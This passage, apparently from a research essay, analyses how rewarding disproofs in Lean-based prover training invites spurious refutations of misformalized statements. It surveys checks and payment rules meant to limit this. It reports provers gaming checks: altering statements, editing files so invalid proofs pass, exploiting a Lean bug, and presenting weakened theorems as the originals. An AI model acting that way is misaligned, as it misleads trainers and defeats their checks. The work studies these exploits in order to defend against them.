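If m = 0.04, q = 0.02, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, then out of 10,000 tasks, 400 are misstated and the agent disproves 360 of them. Another 200 are truly impossible and the agent disproves 60. So 360 of its 420 disproofs, or 86%, are spurious. This share depends only on the ratios m/q and a/b. Here, misstated tasks are twice as common as impossible ones, and the agent is three times as likely to disprove a misstated task as an impossible one, so spurious disproofs outnumber genuine ones by six to one.

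Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Spurious | Genuine | Share spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| A perfect prover (a = b = 1) | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| Flaws are hard to find (a = 0.1) | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Careful review leaves a tenth of the errors (m = 0.004) | 36 | 60 | 38% |
| Ten times as many impossible tasks (q = 0.2) | 360 | 600 | 38% |
| Every goal is achievable (q = 0) | 360 | 0 | 100% |

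Even a perfect prover produces two spurious disproofs for every genuine one, because m and q depend only on the task set.

The bottom row applies to any trainer who collects only known theorems. Every sound disproof is then spurious, however rare the errors are.

In the two runs described earlier, h1's disproofs on open problems exposed only misstatements, while both of GPT-6 Astra's disproofs on FrontierMath Erdős were genuine. Thomas Bloom's review of the Erdős statements lowers m, and Astra probably raises b because it is a stronger model than the one in h1. Both runs produced too few disproofs to show how much each factor contributed to the difference.

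The agent also earns rewards for solutions, so the share of its rewards that comes from spurious disproofs depends on how many tasks it solves. If it solves 40% of the 9,400 tasks that are neither misstated nor impossible, it earns 3,760 rewards for solutions, and spurious disproofs make up only 9% of its total. If the tasks are so hard that it solves 1% of them, it earns 94, and spurious disproofs make up 70%. The same 400 errors therefore have a small effect on training with school problems but could dominate training on research problems.

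### The effort of solving and of hunting for a flaw

An agent given a new statement does not know whether it is true. It has to decide how to divide its effort between trying to prove the statement and looking for flaws in it, for example by testing zero, the empty set and other cases that a careless writer forgets.

Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) at a few hundred dollars per problem. Suppose an agent spends $300 on each attempt and succeeds at that rate. Suppose it can also check each statement for flaws for $5, which is a guess. With m = 0.04 and a = 0.9 as before, this check succeeds 3.6% of the time.

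| Strategy | Chance of a reward | Average cost per task | Cost per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only try to solve the task | 2.5% | $300 | about $11,800 |
| Only hunt for a flaw | 3.6% | $5 | about $140 |
| Hunt for a flaw, then try to solve | 6.1% | $294 | about $4,800 |

Solving problems costs about 85 times as much per reward as looking for flaws in statements. An agent that also seeks rewards for solutions does best by looking for a flaw first, which more than doubles its rewards for slightly less money.

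This conclusion does not depend much on the $5. Let s be the chance of solving a task, c the cost of trying, and d the cost of the hunt. If the agent stops at its first success, hunting first is cheaper whenever

ma / d > s / c.

With the numbers above, this holds for any d below about $420. On easy tasks the comparison reverses. An agent that solves half its tasks for $1 each pays $2 per reward, so a $5 search with a 3.6% chance of success, or about $139 per reward, would not be worthwhile.

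Most trainers do not penalize the agent for computing time, so a reward counts the same whether it took little computation or a lot. The difference can still affect training indirectly. An agent with a limit on the length of its attempts will finish a ten-line refutation more reliably than a thousand-line proof, and an untrained search is more likely to find something short. Li and colleagues gave their easier target a smaller weight for a similar reason, warning that the model could otherwise fall into a "low-difficulty trap" and keep producing short proofs.

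Sensible mathematicians also check the extreme cases of an unfamiliar conjecture first, and this sometimes shows that the conjecture really is false. The habit does harm when the agent stops at a flaw in the formal statement and collects the same reward as for a genuine result.

### How much of the statement the agent controls

The formula treats m as a fixed property of the task set. That is correct only if the agent cannot change the statements.

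With a fixed statement, the trainer supplies the whole text and rejects any submission whose theorem differs from it. The agent can then exploit only errors already in that text, and the trainer can remove each one by correcting the statement. An uncorrected error earns the agent reward every time the statement comes up in training.

Instructions are a weak protection against this kind of exploitation. In the prompt for h1, Moalla and colleagues warn against "false disproof", which means switching to a disproof because a proof looks hard or because the model half remembers something from the literature. The prompt allows a disproof only if the model has a counterexample it can check in Lean or a rigorous proof of the negation, but a disproof of a misstated theorem satisfies that rule.

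**An editable answer or definition.** Some problems ask for a value, so the trainer leaves a gap in the statement for the agent to fill. In one project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, the gap was the schedule of step sizes in an optimization algorithm. The agent found a new schedule and proved that the algorithm converges faster than previous work had shown.

If disproofs are rewarded, an agent can fill such a gap with a wrong answer and refute it, as in Open Quantum Problem 13, and so get the reward without solving the problem. Even a correctly written statement then has a disproof, so m is close to 1 for problems of this kind. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because refuting one answer establishes the other.

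An editable definition is at least as risky, because by editing it the agent can change the theorem's meaning without changing the theorem's text.

An agent given a task in ordinary language may have to formalize it before proving anything. In that case, the agent chooses the statement that determines its own reward.

Even an agent that never mistranslates a goal on purpose can end up with false statements to disprove. Suppose 4% of its translations of true goals are false. If it writes ten translations of a goal and can submit a disproof of any one of them, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%. With 80 translations, about as many per problem as AlphaProof's translator produced, the chance is 96%. Errors in translations of the same problem tend to coincide, so the real figures would be lower, but the agent can keep trying until it gets a statement it can refute.

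Training then makes the mistakes more common. When the goal is true but too hard for the agent to prove, a faithful translation earns no reward, while an unfaithful one that is false can earn credit for a disproof. That reward reinforces both the disproof and the bad translation that made it possible. Having a judge check the translations reduces the number of bad ones that get through, but those the judge misses can still be rewarded. Training cannot introduce new errors into a fixed statement, so letting the agent write its own statement is the most exposed of the arrangements described here.

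A system that writes its own formalization can easily get it wrong, even when no reward encourages the error. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that an automated check accepted one formalization as faithful although its hypotheses about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals contradicted each other. A review of the proof exposed the problem.

*Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system that translates English premises into logic and decides whether a hypothesis is true, false or uncertain. A repair stage changed 378 verdicts, and 52 of the new ones were wrong. In 41 of those 52, the formalized premises contradicted each other, so the prover could have derived anything from them. It always tried to prove the hypothesis before its negation, and all 41 hypotheses came out as true. If it had tried the negation first, it would have "disproved" all 41 from the same contradictions.

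A further 28 of the changed verdicts rested on contradictory premises and were right only because the hypothesis happened to be true. Some of the contradictions came from small translation choices. In 17 cases the translation allowed both halves of an "either … or" premise to hold, when the puzzle meant exactly one. Negating the whole statement instead of only the conclusion would block these false disproofs, but it would not help when the translation is simply false.

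### Exploits that provers have learned

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR*, measured how often a prover changed the statement it had to prove as training went on. They train two models together. One combines existing problems into harder ones, which a translator then turns into Lean, and the other tries to prove the results. During its long reasoning the prover sometimes rewrites the statement and proves the new version. Normally such a proof earns 0.5 instead of 1, but in one run Wang and colleagues removed the penalty. These are the shares of statements that the prover altered in at least one of 16 attempts:

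| Training step | Altered, without the penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 4 | 74% |

With the penalty, the share stayed below 40%. Wang and colleagues call the rise a clear sign of reward hacking and say the prover was simplifying statements. They are probably right, but they also removed the penalty for the model that composes the problems, which normally earns less when the prover alters its problems. Some of the rise may therefore come from odder problems rather than a change in the prover. The prover also altered many statements at step 0, so it must have had the tendency before this training.

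Even the reduced reward can leave an incentive to alter the statement. If a prover has a 20% chance of proving the original statement and a 90% chance of proving an easier one for half the reward, its average reward is 0.2 for attempting the original and 0.45 for attempting the easier one. Wang and colleagues chose a mild penalty because they feared that a strict ban would also suppress the model's ability to correct itself.

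*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), by Jianing Wang, Jianfei Zhang and colleagues, describes a larger and more sudden case at the Chinese company Meituan. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that passed the checks rose sharply. The checks confirmed that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem and had learned to get invalid proofs accepted that way.

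The team wrote a stricter check, went back to the 80th step and resumed training from there. They then compared the two models on 1,024 training problems:

| Model | Passed the old checks | Also passed the new check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the old checks, step 100 | 999 (97.6%) | 286 (27.9%) |
| Trained with the new check, step 96 | 702 (68.6%) | 499 (48.7%) |

By the stricter standard, about 71% of the first model's apparent successes were fakes. The first model also produced far fewer valid proofs than the second, so the exploit had displaced real proofs as well as adding fake ones. The repaired training did not remove the behaviour entirely, since the new check still rejected 203 proofs from the second model that the old checks would have passed.

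*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an earlier case in which DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited a bug in an old version of Lean to get invalid proofs past the compiler.

These exploits are not spurious disproofs, but they show that a prover can learn within a few dozen training steps to pass a check without doing the intended work, and that this can displace the intended work. A spurious disproof would be harder to catch. Meituan's team could stop the cheating with a better checker because the proofs were invalid, but a disproof of a misstated theorem that the prover cannot change is valid and would pass the improved check too.

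Li and colleagues come closest to testing whether rewarding disproofs makes a model better at refuting bad statements. Training nearly doubled their models' success on theorems with a deleted hypothesis, and the models also refuted more wrong translations than any competitor. Finding bad translations was one of the researchers' goals, so the models were not reward hacking, but a badly designed reward would train the same skill by accident.

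An and colleagues tested coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on research-level proofs in ordinary language. The agents sometimes changed a quantifier, added an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case, and then presented the result as the original theorem. An and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and because they tested finished models, their results do not show that a particular reward caused it. All the changes they list could make a claim easier to prove. If disproofs also earned credit, agents could be rewarded for changes that make a claim easier to disprove, such as dropping an assumption. Whether models would make those changes too is a guess.

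Tsoukalas and colleagues saw a related fault in their agent. When it could not solve a problem, it often moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the target and left that lemma unproved, even when instructed not to. Lean rejected these attempts as incomplete, so they earned nothing. An agent that formalized its own goals would have more opportunity for such evasions, because Lean does not check whether a formal statement matches the original problem.

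A fairly simple experiment could test the remaining inference directly. A trainer could plant errors in a set of known theorems, train two copies of a model on them, only one of which is rewarded for disproofs, and give both a fresh set of sound and faulty statements. If the argument is right, the copy rewarded for disproofs should spend more of its effort trying to disprove statements, including true ones.

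### Reasons to expect less exploitation

The best counter-evidence is that AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 statements in the "solved" sample of *Formal Conjectures*, four of which have no proof. It had ten runs with a budget of 1,000 simulations and ten with 16,000. If faulty statements always had short refutations, it should have found some.

But four statements are very few. If AlphaProof could refute half of all such statements, the chance of picking four that it could not refute would still be 1 in 16. The ten repeated runs add little, since a refutation that is out of reach in one run is likely to be out of reach in the next. Some of the four may also be impossible to refute, because the audit calls them unprovable but does not say that they are false.

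Reviewers also use AlphaProof itself to screen new submissions, so the set had probably already lost the errors that it could easily refute. The model had 3 billion parameters and searched without further training on the problems, so the result doesn't show what an agent would learn if disproofs earned a reward. It does show that a low value of *a* is realistic for statements that people and provers have already checked.

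*AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project to formalize statistical learning theory in which three false statements survived several rounds of checking by AI. One used a sum of rectangles as an upper bound on an integral, which fails unless the function only rises or only falls. The agent working on the statements failed to refute them. It kept leaving the proofs unfinished and suggested increasingly drastic rewrites, and a person eventually constructed the counterexamples. The agent seems to have been trying to prove the statements throughout, so the case doesn't show whether it would have refuted them if disproofs had been rewarded. It is still evidence against assuming that a = 0.9 is typical.

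Common training practices would also remove some of the easiest rewards. *Aristotle* trains only on proofs that pass a nontriviality test, and it uses a judge to discard formal proofs that do not match a known informal one. A refutation at n = 0 might well fail the first test, and a disproof of a theorem with a known proof should fail the second. *Seed-Prover* leaves out problems that its model proves more than a quarter of the time, and Wang and colleagues leave out those that theirs proves more than half the time. If a trainer applied the same limits to disproofs, a flawed statement that the agent disproves in nine of ten attempts would soon drop out of the training set.

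Flaws that the agent finds in one attempt out of ten would remain. The agent also has the most left to learn from these flaws, and it would keep earning reward from them until it had become good at finding them.

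## Checking a statement before and after a disproof

A trainer can look for errors in a formal statement before an agent sees it, when the agent submits a disproof, and after the disproof has passed the checker. Early checks keep bad statements out of training, but later checks can also use the disproof, which often shows where the error is.

### Can the hypotheses hold together?

A cheap first check is to prove that a theorem's hypotheses can all be true at once, by giving one example that satisfies them. The earlier claim that every prime is odd has one hypothesis, that n is prime, and the number 2 satisfies it:

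```lean
example : ∃ n : ℕ, n.Prime := ⟨2, Nat.prime_two⟩
```

This check needs only the formal statement, and it catches vacuous ones, such as the CombiBench problem about periods. The statement n − 1 + 1 = n has no hypotheses, so it passes.

The example usually takes a line or two, but if nobody has constructed the kind of object it requires, finding one may be a research problem. Some theorems are also meant to have contradictory hypotheses, because a proof by contradiction starts from them.

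Software can run this check and similar ones on every statement. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for a counterexample, tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, and deletes each hypothesis in turn to see whether it is needed. One example is n − m + m = n for natural numbers with m ≤ n. When the tool deleted m ≤ n, random testing found the counterexample n = 0 and m = 1 in under half a second.

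They ran these probes on 1,527 translations that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The tool found a counterexample or a contradiction in 47, all but two of which had been labelled unfaithful. However, it caught only about 5% of the unfaithful translations. Most of the others were true and consistent but stated the wrong thing, which no tool can detect from the formal statement alone. Each probe takes about 0.3 seconds, so there is little reason to skip this check, but passing it is only weak evidence that a translation is faithful.

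### Test facts and known cases

A test fact is a small claim about a definition that should obviously hold. The faulty definition of odd coefficients would have failed this one:

```lean
example : Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs 1 := sorry
```

The constant polynomial 1 has one coefficient, which is odd. The faulty definition also includes the coefficient of x, which is 0, so nobody can replace the `sorry` with a proof.

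*Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 such tests and 608 basic facts about new definitions, which together make up 36% of the collection. They take some effort to write, but most have short proofs, and one good test protects every theorem that uses the definition it checks.

The faulty definition of polynomial growth covered only finite groups, so a test on the integers would have exposed the error, but a test on a finite group would not. Tests should also include an example that the definition ought to exclude, because a definition that is too loose passes every test on examples that belong.

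Known special cases test the whole statement in the same way. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture is that one exists for every size 4k. *Formal Conjectures* suggests stating the known cases, up to k = 166, next to the general conjecture. If a prover refutes a known case, the formal version contains an error, whether or not the conjecture is true.

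This check requires someone who knows what has already been proved, and it misses errors outside the cases tried. Testing n − 1 + 1 = n at n = 5 would reveal nothing wrong. The smallest permitted value is usually the most useful to try.

### Two translations of the same goal

Another check is to have two people or models translate the goal separately and then prove the two versions equivalent. If one translator wrote n − 1 + 1 = n over `Nat` and the other over `Int`, Lean could refute the first and prove the second, which would expose the error.

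The check catches mistakes that only one translator made. It requires a second translation and a proof that the two are equivalent. The tools described earlier failed to find such a proof for about half the pairs of correct translations, so a failure to prove equivalence is only a reason to look at the translations again.

A successful equivalence proof can also mislead, because any two false statements are equivalent, as are any two true ones. For example, the claim that n − 1 + 1 = n over `Nat` is equivalent to "every natural number is 7". *Ground False* calls this "coincidental agreement". It is less of a worry for open conjectures, because a prover that cannot settle either version has to derive one from the other.

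Two similar models are also likely to make the same mistake, because they have learned from much of the same text and Lean code. Both tend to read "n" as a natural number, and if the source leaves out "n is positive", both miss the omission. Two of the translations that Che and colleagues tested contain this mistake. The exercise, from a textbook by Ireland and Rosen, is to show that n divides (n − 1)! whenever n is neither prime nor 4. Both translations used the natural numbers and allowed n = 0. In Lean, 0 − 1 is 0 and 0! is 1. Since 0 does not divide 1, both translations are false, but the person who labelled them had marked both as faithful.

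Suppose two translators each get 10% of goals wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of goals, often in different ways that the equivalence check would reveal. If the second repeats the first one's error half the time, 5% of goals get the same wrong statement twice and pass the check. A trainer can reduce this overlap by asking for different formulations, such as one over the natural numbers and one over the integers with n > 0, or by having a person write one.

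### Reading the statement

Some errors show up only when someone who understands the subject compares the formal statement with the goal. This comparison takes the most effort of any check before use. It can catch any type of error, but it is less reliable than one might hope.

For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing 50 formal statements by hand. The team, which included experienced Lean users, reviewed every statement in depth. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. In another seven cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it. One of those theorems bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ = 1 because log 1 is 0.

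The audit prompt told the models to try special cases. It also invited them to look for an easy proof or disproof, which would indicate a misformalization and "would be a wonderful outcome". This uses the search for disproofs to catch errors before a statement can earn anyone a reward. The team fixed the errors before release. By October 2026, other groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the statements, so at least those 40 are not false.

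Reviewers also make mistakes on easier material. Zhang and colleagues report in their study of textbook translations that a majority of their human reviewers accepted at least three translations that Lean shows to be unfaithful.

Part of the difficulty is knowing what to read. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, leave out proofs, as MechAlign does, and count the declarations that a reviewer still needs to see:

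| Theorem | Declarations it depends on | Declarations to read |
|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| A constructed process is a Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem in quantum field theory | 196 | 94 |
| A security result for digital signatures | 9 | 8 |

The saving is larger when more of the project consists of proofs rather than definitions. The counts exclude Mathlib, which Yanahama and Sannai treat as trusted, so a reader can still overlook Mathlib's default values.

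Someone who did not write a statement should review it. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a team of AI agents that formalizes research papers. One agent writes the Lean statements, and another, which cannot edit them, compares each one with the target that people supplied. Large-scale proving starts only after the second agent finds no mismatch.

### At submission

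When an agent submits a disproof, the trainer needs to know that it disproves the assigned statement. The trainer keeps a trusted file containing the target statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. In the subtraction example, the target is the negated statement from the two-line disproof.

According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, Comparator compiles the trusted file and the submission in a sandbox. It confirms that the target and everything its wording depends on are the same in both. Then it checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs the submission through the kernel again. SafeVerify, an older tool, works on files that are already compiled. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it compares each declaration's name and type in the trusted file with those in the submission, along with the contents of each finished definition.

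These tools stop an agent from substituting another theorem or definition, and they require little more than the computing time to compile and recheck the files. But the trainer must not compile the submission before running them, because code inside it could alter the trusted file.

The two-line disproof of n − 1 + 1 = n passes every step because it matches the trainer's text, which contains the error. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) recommends publishing trusted target files for well-known conjectures but warns that these could also be misformalized.

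Exact matching also rejects honest repairs. Che and colleagues altered 50 theorems, for example by dropping a hypothesis, locked the altered statements and asked a model to prove them. Most of the altered statements were false. In one run the model restored the missing hypothesis and submitted the corrected theorem, which the tool rejected as it would have rejected a cheat. This is still the right behaviour for training, since an agent allowed to correct statements could also corrupt them, but the agent needs another way to report the fault.

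Statements with a gap for the answer need more checking than these tools provide. Suppose the trainer asks whether P is true by setting the theorem `P ↔ answer`, where the agent fills in `answer`. The agent can define `answer` as P itself and prove `P ↔ P`. Comparator's instructions require a further verifier, possibly a person, to check every such solution. *Formal Conjectures* has since moved to stating P directly for yes-or-no questions, so a solver has to prove either P or its negation.

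### After a disproof

Once a disproof has passed, the trainer can extract the counterexample and test it against the informal goal. In the two-line disproof, the counterexample is n = 0. The informal goal holds for n = 0 in ordinary arithmetic, so the counterexample refutes only the formal statement.

This test takes seconds for numbers and other finite objects. The trainer should do it by hand or with a program that does not use the Lean definitions, because reusing them may repeat the same error. A mathematician needs to check abstract objects, such as the non-Hausdorff spaces that refuted the faulty Poincaré statement.

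A 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive has an example of each outcome, both from ProverBench. One problem is to prove that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ for positive whole numbers. The Lean version names the sum z in a hypothesis, but the z in the conclusion is an unrelated variable. Niels Voss refuted it by setting the five original variables to 1 and the unrelated z to 3, since 4 − 1 = 3 divides 3. In the real problem the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, which 3 does not divide, so this counterexample does not apply. The other problem claims that certain fractions p/q lie within 1/q² of a real number α. With α = −2 the distance is at least 2, which exceeds 1/q². This refutes the English text as well, so correcting only the Lean version would have left a false problem.

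A counterexample that transfers can still leave the intended question unanswered, as N = 1 does in Ben Green's problem about sums. If a counterexample doesn't transfer, the goal may still be false for another reason.

The next test is to repair the statement and see whether the disproof survives. The two-line disproof survives neither of the repairs suggested earlier. With the hypothesis n > 0 added, the trainer can go further and prove the repaired statement, which rules out any disproof:

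```lean
theorem sub_then_add_fixed (n : Nat) (h : 0 < n) : n - 1 + 1 = n := by
  omega
```

Rerunning an old disproof takes almost no effort, but a disproof that still works after a repair is good evidence only if the repair fixed every error. In the ProverBench problem about x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, the same counterexample still worked after one of the three errors was fixed. The repaired statement is also new, so it has to go through the earlier checks again.

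The third step is to send the goal, the statement, the disproof and the attempted repair to a reviewer. For n − 1 + 1 = n, the reviewer must decide what kind of subtraction the goal involves. If the goal was about the counter that stops at zero, repairing the statement would hide a correct answer. The first two tests cannot settle this because they assume one reading of the goal. Reviewing a disproof takes less time than reviewing a whole collection, because the reviewer has a specific case to consider.

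### Disproofs without a counterexample

In Lean's classical logic, an agent can prove that a counterexample exists without saying which object it is. For example, a well-known argument refutes the claim that aᵇ is irrational whenever a and b are. Let c be √2 to the power √2. If c is rational, then a = b = √2 is a counterexample. If c is irrational, then a = c, b = √2 is a counterexample, because c to the power √2 is 2. The proof doesn't show which case holds, but a reviewer can check both candidates against the informal claim.

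Other disproofs, such as GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős Problem 1, do not offer even a short list. No single set of n numbers can refute the problem's lower bound of c · 2ⁿ, because c may be any positive constant. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the proof gives no information about how large n must be for a given c, though they think a little more work could supply it.

The trainer can then ask for a concrete consequence. In the best sets known before, the largest number was about 0.22 · 2ⁿ. If somebody extracted an explicit set whose largest number was below 0.2 · 2ⁿ, and n were not too large, an ordinary program could confirm that all its subset sums differ. This would show that the argument is about the sets Erdős meant, though it would not prove the whole result.

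For Problem 74, the formal proof establishes only that a suitable function f exists. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the argument appears to work when f(n) is roughly log n / log log n. Naming the function lets mathematicians see that it grows to infinity. A faulty statement might have let the agent choose one that does not.

If no concrete consequence is available, somebody has to read the argument, as Bloom did for both problems. It helps to check whether it would also refute something known to be true. For Problem 1, Erdős and Leo Moser proved that the largest number is at least a constant times 2ⁿ/√n. If the new construction went below that bound, either the argument or the formal statement would be wrong.

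Repeating the run does not replace this reading. Astra's six disproofs of Problem 74 seem to contain three distinct arguments. This is reassuring about the mathematics, but all three arguments start from the same Lean statement.

### Repairing a whole collection

*Formal Conjectures* combines many of these checks in a cycle. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject reviews each contribution, and AlphaProof attempts it before it enters the collection. Afterwards, automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and people inspect the results. If a result settles the intended problem, the maintainers mark the problem as solved. If it exposes an error, they correct the statement, and the provers try the new version. If the error was in the source, the maintainers also report it, and these reports have led to changes in several problems on Bloom's Erdős website.

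Browning and colleagues count 511 fixes that the project had merged by October 2026, more than the 291 it has classified by type. The cycle is best at finding errors that a prover can exploit, which are the ones that matter most for disproof credit. It cannot find an error in a statement that the provers can neither prove nor disprove, which is partly why a later audit still found unfaithful statements.

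The project also publishes frozen versions for comparing provers, and corrections appear only in the next version. This keeps scores comparable, but it leaves statements in the frozen versions that the maintainers know are wrong. A trainer has no such reason to wait and can withdraw a faulty statement immediately.

A repair can also invalidate earlier reviews. Che and colleagues give the example of a function `clamp` that forces a number into an interval. Somebody rewrites it in a way that changes its behavior only on empty intervals. Every proof still compiles and no theorem's text has changed, but five reviewed theorems now depend on a different definition. Their tool stores a fingerprint of each reviewed statement and the definitions it depends on, and flags the statement for a new review when either changes. They tested it on 229 revisions of Mathlib files, treating all 12,898 theorems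 as already reviewed. The tool flagged 118. Comparing only the text of each theorem would have missed 78 of these.

*Ground False* repaired ProofNet in a single pass over a fixed set of exercises. It classified the errors from its audit by provability, logical strength and root cause, and used the same semi-automated pipeline to produce a corrected set, ProofNet-Verified. The pipeline's Lean checks can establish that a statement is false, but the statements that were unfaithful without being false could only have been found by comparing them with the English.

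A faulty formal statement is easier to repair when the original is a known theorem. When a prover refutes a formal version of a textbook exercise, the maintainers can assume that the formal version is wrong and start correcting it. With an open conjecture, they first have to find out whether the disproof also applies to the conjecture itself.

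## What a disproof should earn

A counterexample sometimes refutes a conjecture as worded but leaves the intended question open. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) cover this case for seven problems, each with a prize of $1 million. If a counterexample "effectively resolves" the problem, the institute may award the prize. If the problem survives after rewording or the exclusion of a special case, the institute may instead pay a small sum from a different fund.

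A trainer can choose among more rules than these. In the comparison below, a solution always earns 1.

### Six payment rules

The simplest rule is to give no reward for a disproof, as in *Seed-Prover*. The agent then works on proofs and has no reason to hunt for flaws in the formal statement. But it also gets no reward for a genuine disproof, such as GPT-6 Astra's of Erdős Problem 74, and on a false statement it can earn a reward only by getting a fake proof past the checker. Disproofs can still help the agent without being rewarded. In AlphaProof Nexus, Tsoukalas and colleagues let the agent send intermediate goals to AlphaProof, and any disproof goes into the prompt for the next attempt. This helps the agent drop false lemmas, but disproving one doesn't end the task.

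Under full credit, a disproof earns 1, like a proof. This suits open conjectures with carefully checked statements, because the agent can work in whichever direction looks more promising. When statements haven't been carefully checked, the agent can collect the full reward by refuting a mistranslation. It earns nothing for noticing that a statement is too weak, or for suspecting an error that it can't turn into a proof. The h1 system of Moalla and colleagues doesn't reward these observations, since its checker accepts only proofs and disproofs. They also instruct the model that summarises failed attempts never to repeat that a problem is "impossible". This keeps the agent from giving up, but it could also remove a correct suspicion about the statement.

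With reduced credit, a disproof earns a fraction k of the reward for a proof. On hard tasks, k has to be tiny to discourage hunting for flaws. In the earlier example of research problems, hunting for flaws cost the agent about $140 per reward, while solving tasks cost about $11,800. Hunting therefore remains cheaper for the same reward until k falls below 140/11,800, or about 1.2%. At that level, a genuine disproof earns almost nothing, although it can take as much work as a proof. Wang and colleagues tested giving half the reward for proofs of altered statements, which limited the alterations but did not end them.

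A trainer can also withhold credit until a person has compared the disproof with the goal, so that the agent gains only from disproofs that convince a reviewer. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* make this comparison for every result on an open conjecture. Tsoukalas and colleagues added a check for 492 conjectures that a model had translated into Lean from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gives the first few terms of the sequence. People later reviewed the agent's proofs and counted 44 as correctly stated and new.

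The wait can be long. The Clay Mathematics Institute, for example, requires at least two years between publication and a prize. In September 2026, OpenAI proved two of the four alternatives in the official description of the institute's Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, the institute then called the problem "apparently" settled but did not award the prize. Training can continue in the meantime, because the trainer can store the disproofs and use the approved ones in a later round. Reviewers may also reject honest work they can't follow, and an agent may learn to produce disproofs whose faults reviewers tend to miss.

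A stricter rule is to reward a disproof only if its counterexample also refutes the informal goal. The two-line disproof of n − 1 + 1 = n would then earn nothing. This rule encourages the agent to look for explicit counterexamples that make sense outside Lean. Genuine disproofs without an explicit counterexample, such as Astra's disproof of Erdős Problem 1, receive no reward unless the trainer accepts other evidence.

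An agent can get around this rule if the informal text is itself faulty. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra compile a list of 100 conjectures in geometric analysis and predict which ones it could settle. It then answered 11 of the 92 that were still open. Two of those answers worked only because the list had left out conditions. In one of them, setting a number a to 0 left an equation that imposed no real condition. An automated judge had accepted all the study's Lean files as faithful, including those for these two answers, presumably because they matched the faulty text. Khaitan and colleagues gave no credit for either answer. The success rate would have been 11 of 92 (12.0%) with both included. Their main result is 9 of 87 (10.3%), which excludes these two entries and three others that were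 not clear true-or-false questions.

Finally, a trainer can give a separate, smaller reward for reporting that a statement is false as written and differs from its source. The agent would submit the disproof, point out the mismatch and perhaps suggest a repair, so it could disclose a flaw without claiming to have settled the goal. Reports of statements that are too weak would earn nothing unless the trainer also accepted a suspiciously easy proof as evidence. An agent could exploit this reward by presenting harmless differences as defects or by reporting the same defect repeatedly. To prevent repeats, the trainer can reward only the first report and then withdraw the statement, much as Hubert and colleagues stopped AlphaProof from practising on statements it had disproved. The reward also has to be small, for the same reason as k.

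People have used several of these rules only to score finished models or to award prizes:

| Rule | Use so far | Status as a training reward for disproofs |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | *Seed-Prover* | Used in training, but not compared with other rules |
| Full credit | FrontierMath Erdős and h1; Xin and colleagues also trained on disproofs | Used in training, but not compared with other rules |
| Reduced credit | Wang and colleagues, for altered statements | Proposal |
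| Held until review | Clay prizes, *Formal Conjectures* | Proposal |
| Only if the goal fails too | Khaitan and colleagues, for scoring | Proposal |
| Separate fee for defects | Clay's small prize | Proposal |

Li and colleagues compared two rewards for disproofs, one of which gave partial credit for an easier target. But their tasks had no informal goals, so the comparison could not show how either reward affects the exploitation of specification errors.

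### How often to audit

If reviewing every disproof takes too long, the trainer can pay r immediately, review a random sample and charge a penalty p for each spurious disproof it finds. Let c be the chance that the trainer catches a given spurious disproof. On average, submitting one earns the agent

(1 − c)r − cp.

This is zero or less when

c ≥ r / (r + p).

The reward for a disproof should be compared with zero, because a false statement has no proof and the agent cannot honestly earn the reward for a solution.

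The chance c is the share of disproofs that the trainer audits, multiplied by the chance that a reviewer recognises a spurious one. With r = 1, the rule gives:

| Penalty p | Required chance of catching it | Share to audit if reviewers recognise 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Not achievable |
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 12.5% |

Reducing the credit also helps. With r = 0.5 and p = 1, the required chance falls from 50% to 33%.

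A large penalty works only if training applies it in full. With p = 4 and c = 20%, an agent gains 4 from four undetected exploits and loses 4 on the fifth, which is caught, so it breaks even. But if the training software raises every reward below −1 to −1, the penalty is effectively 1, and the trainer has to catch half of the exploits to cancel out the gains.

Trainers may need fewer reviews than it seems, because they often sample many attempts at the same task. If the task's goal is achievable, every valid disproof of its statement is spurious, so one review can cover them all. In the earlier example, the agent disproved 420 of 10,000 tasks, which would take 105 hours to review at 15 minutes each. A trainer with that much time for review can hold the credit until each review is done and needs little or no penalty. Even if reviewers miss a fifth of the spurious disproofs, a penalty of p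 = 0.25 is enough.

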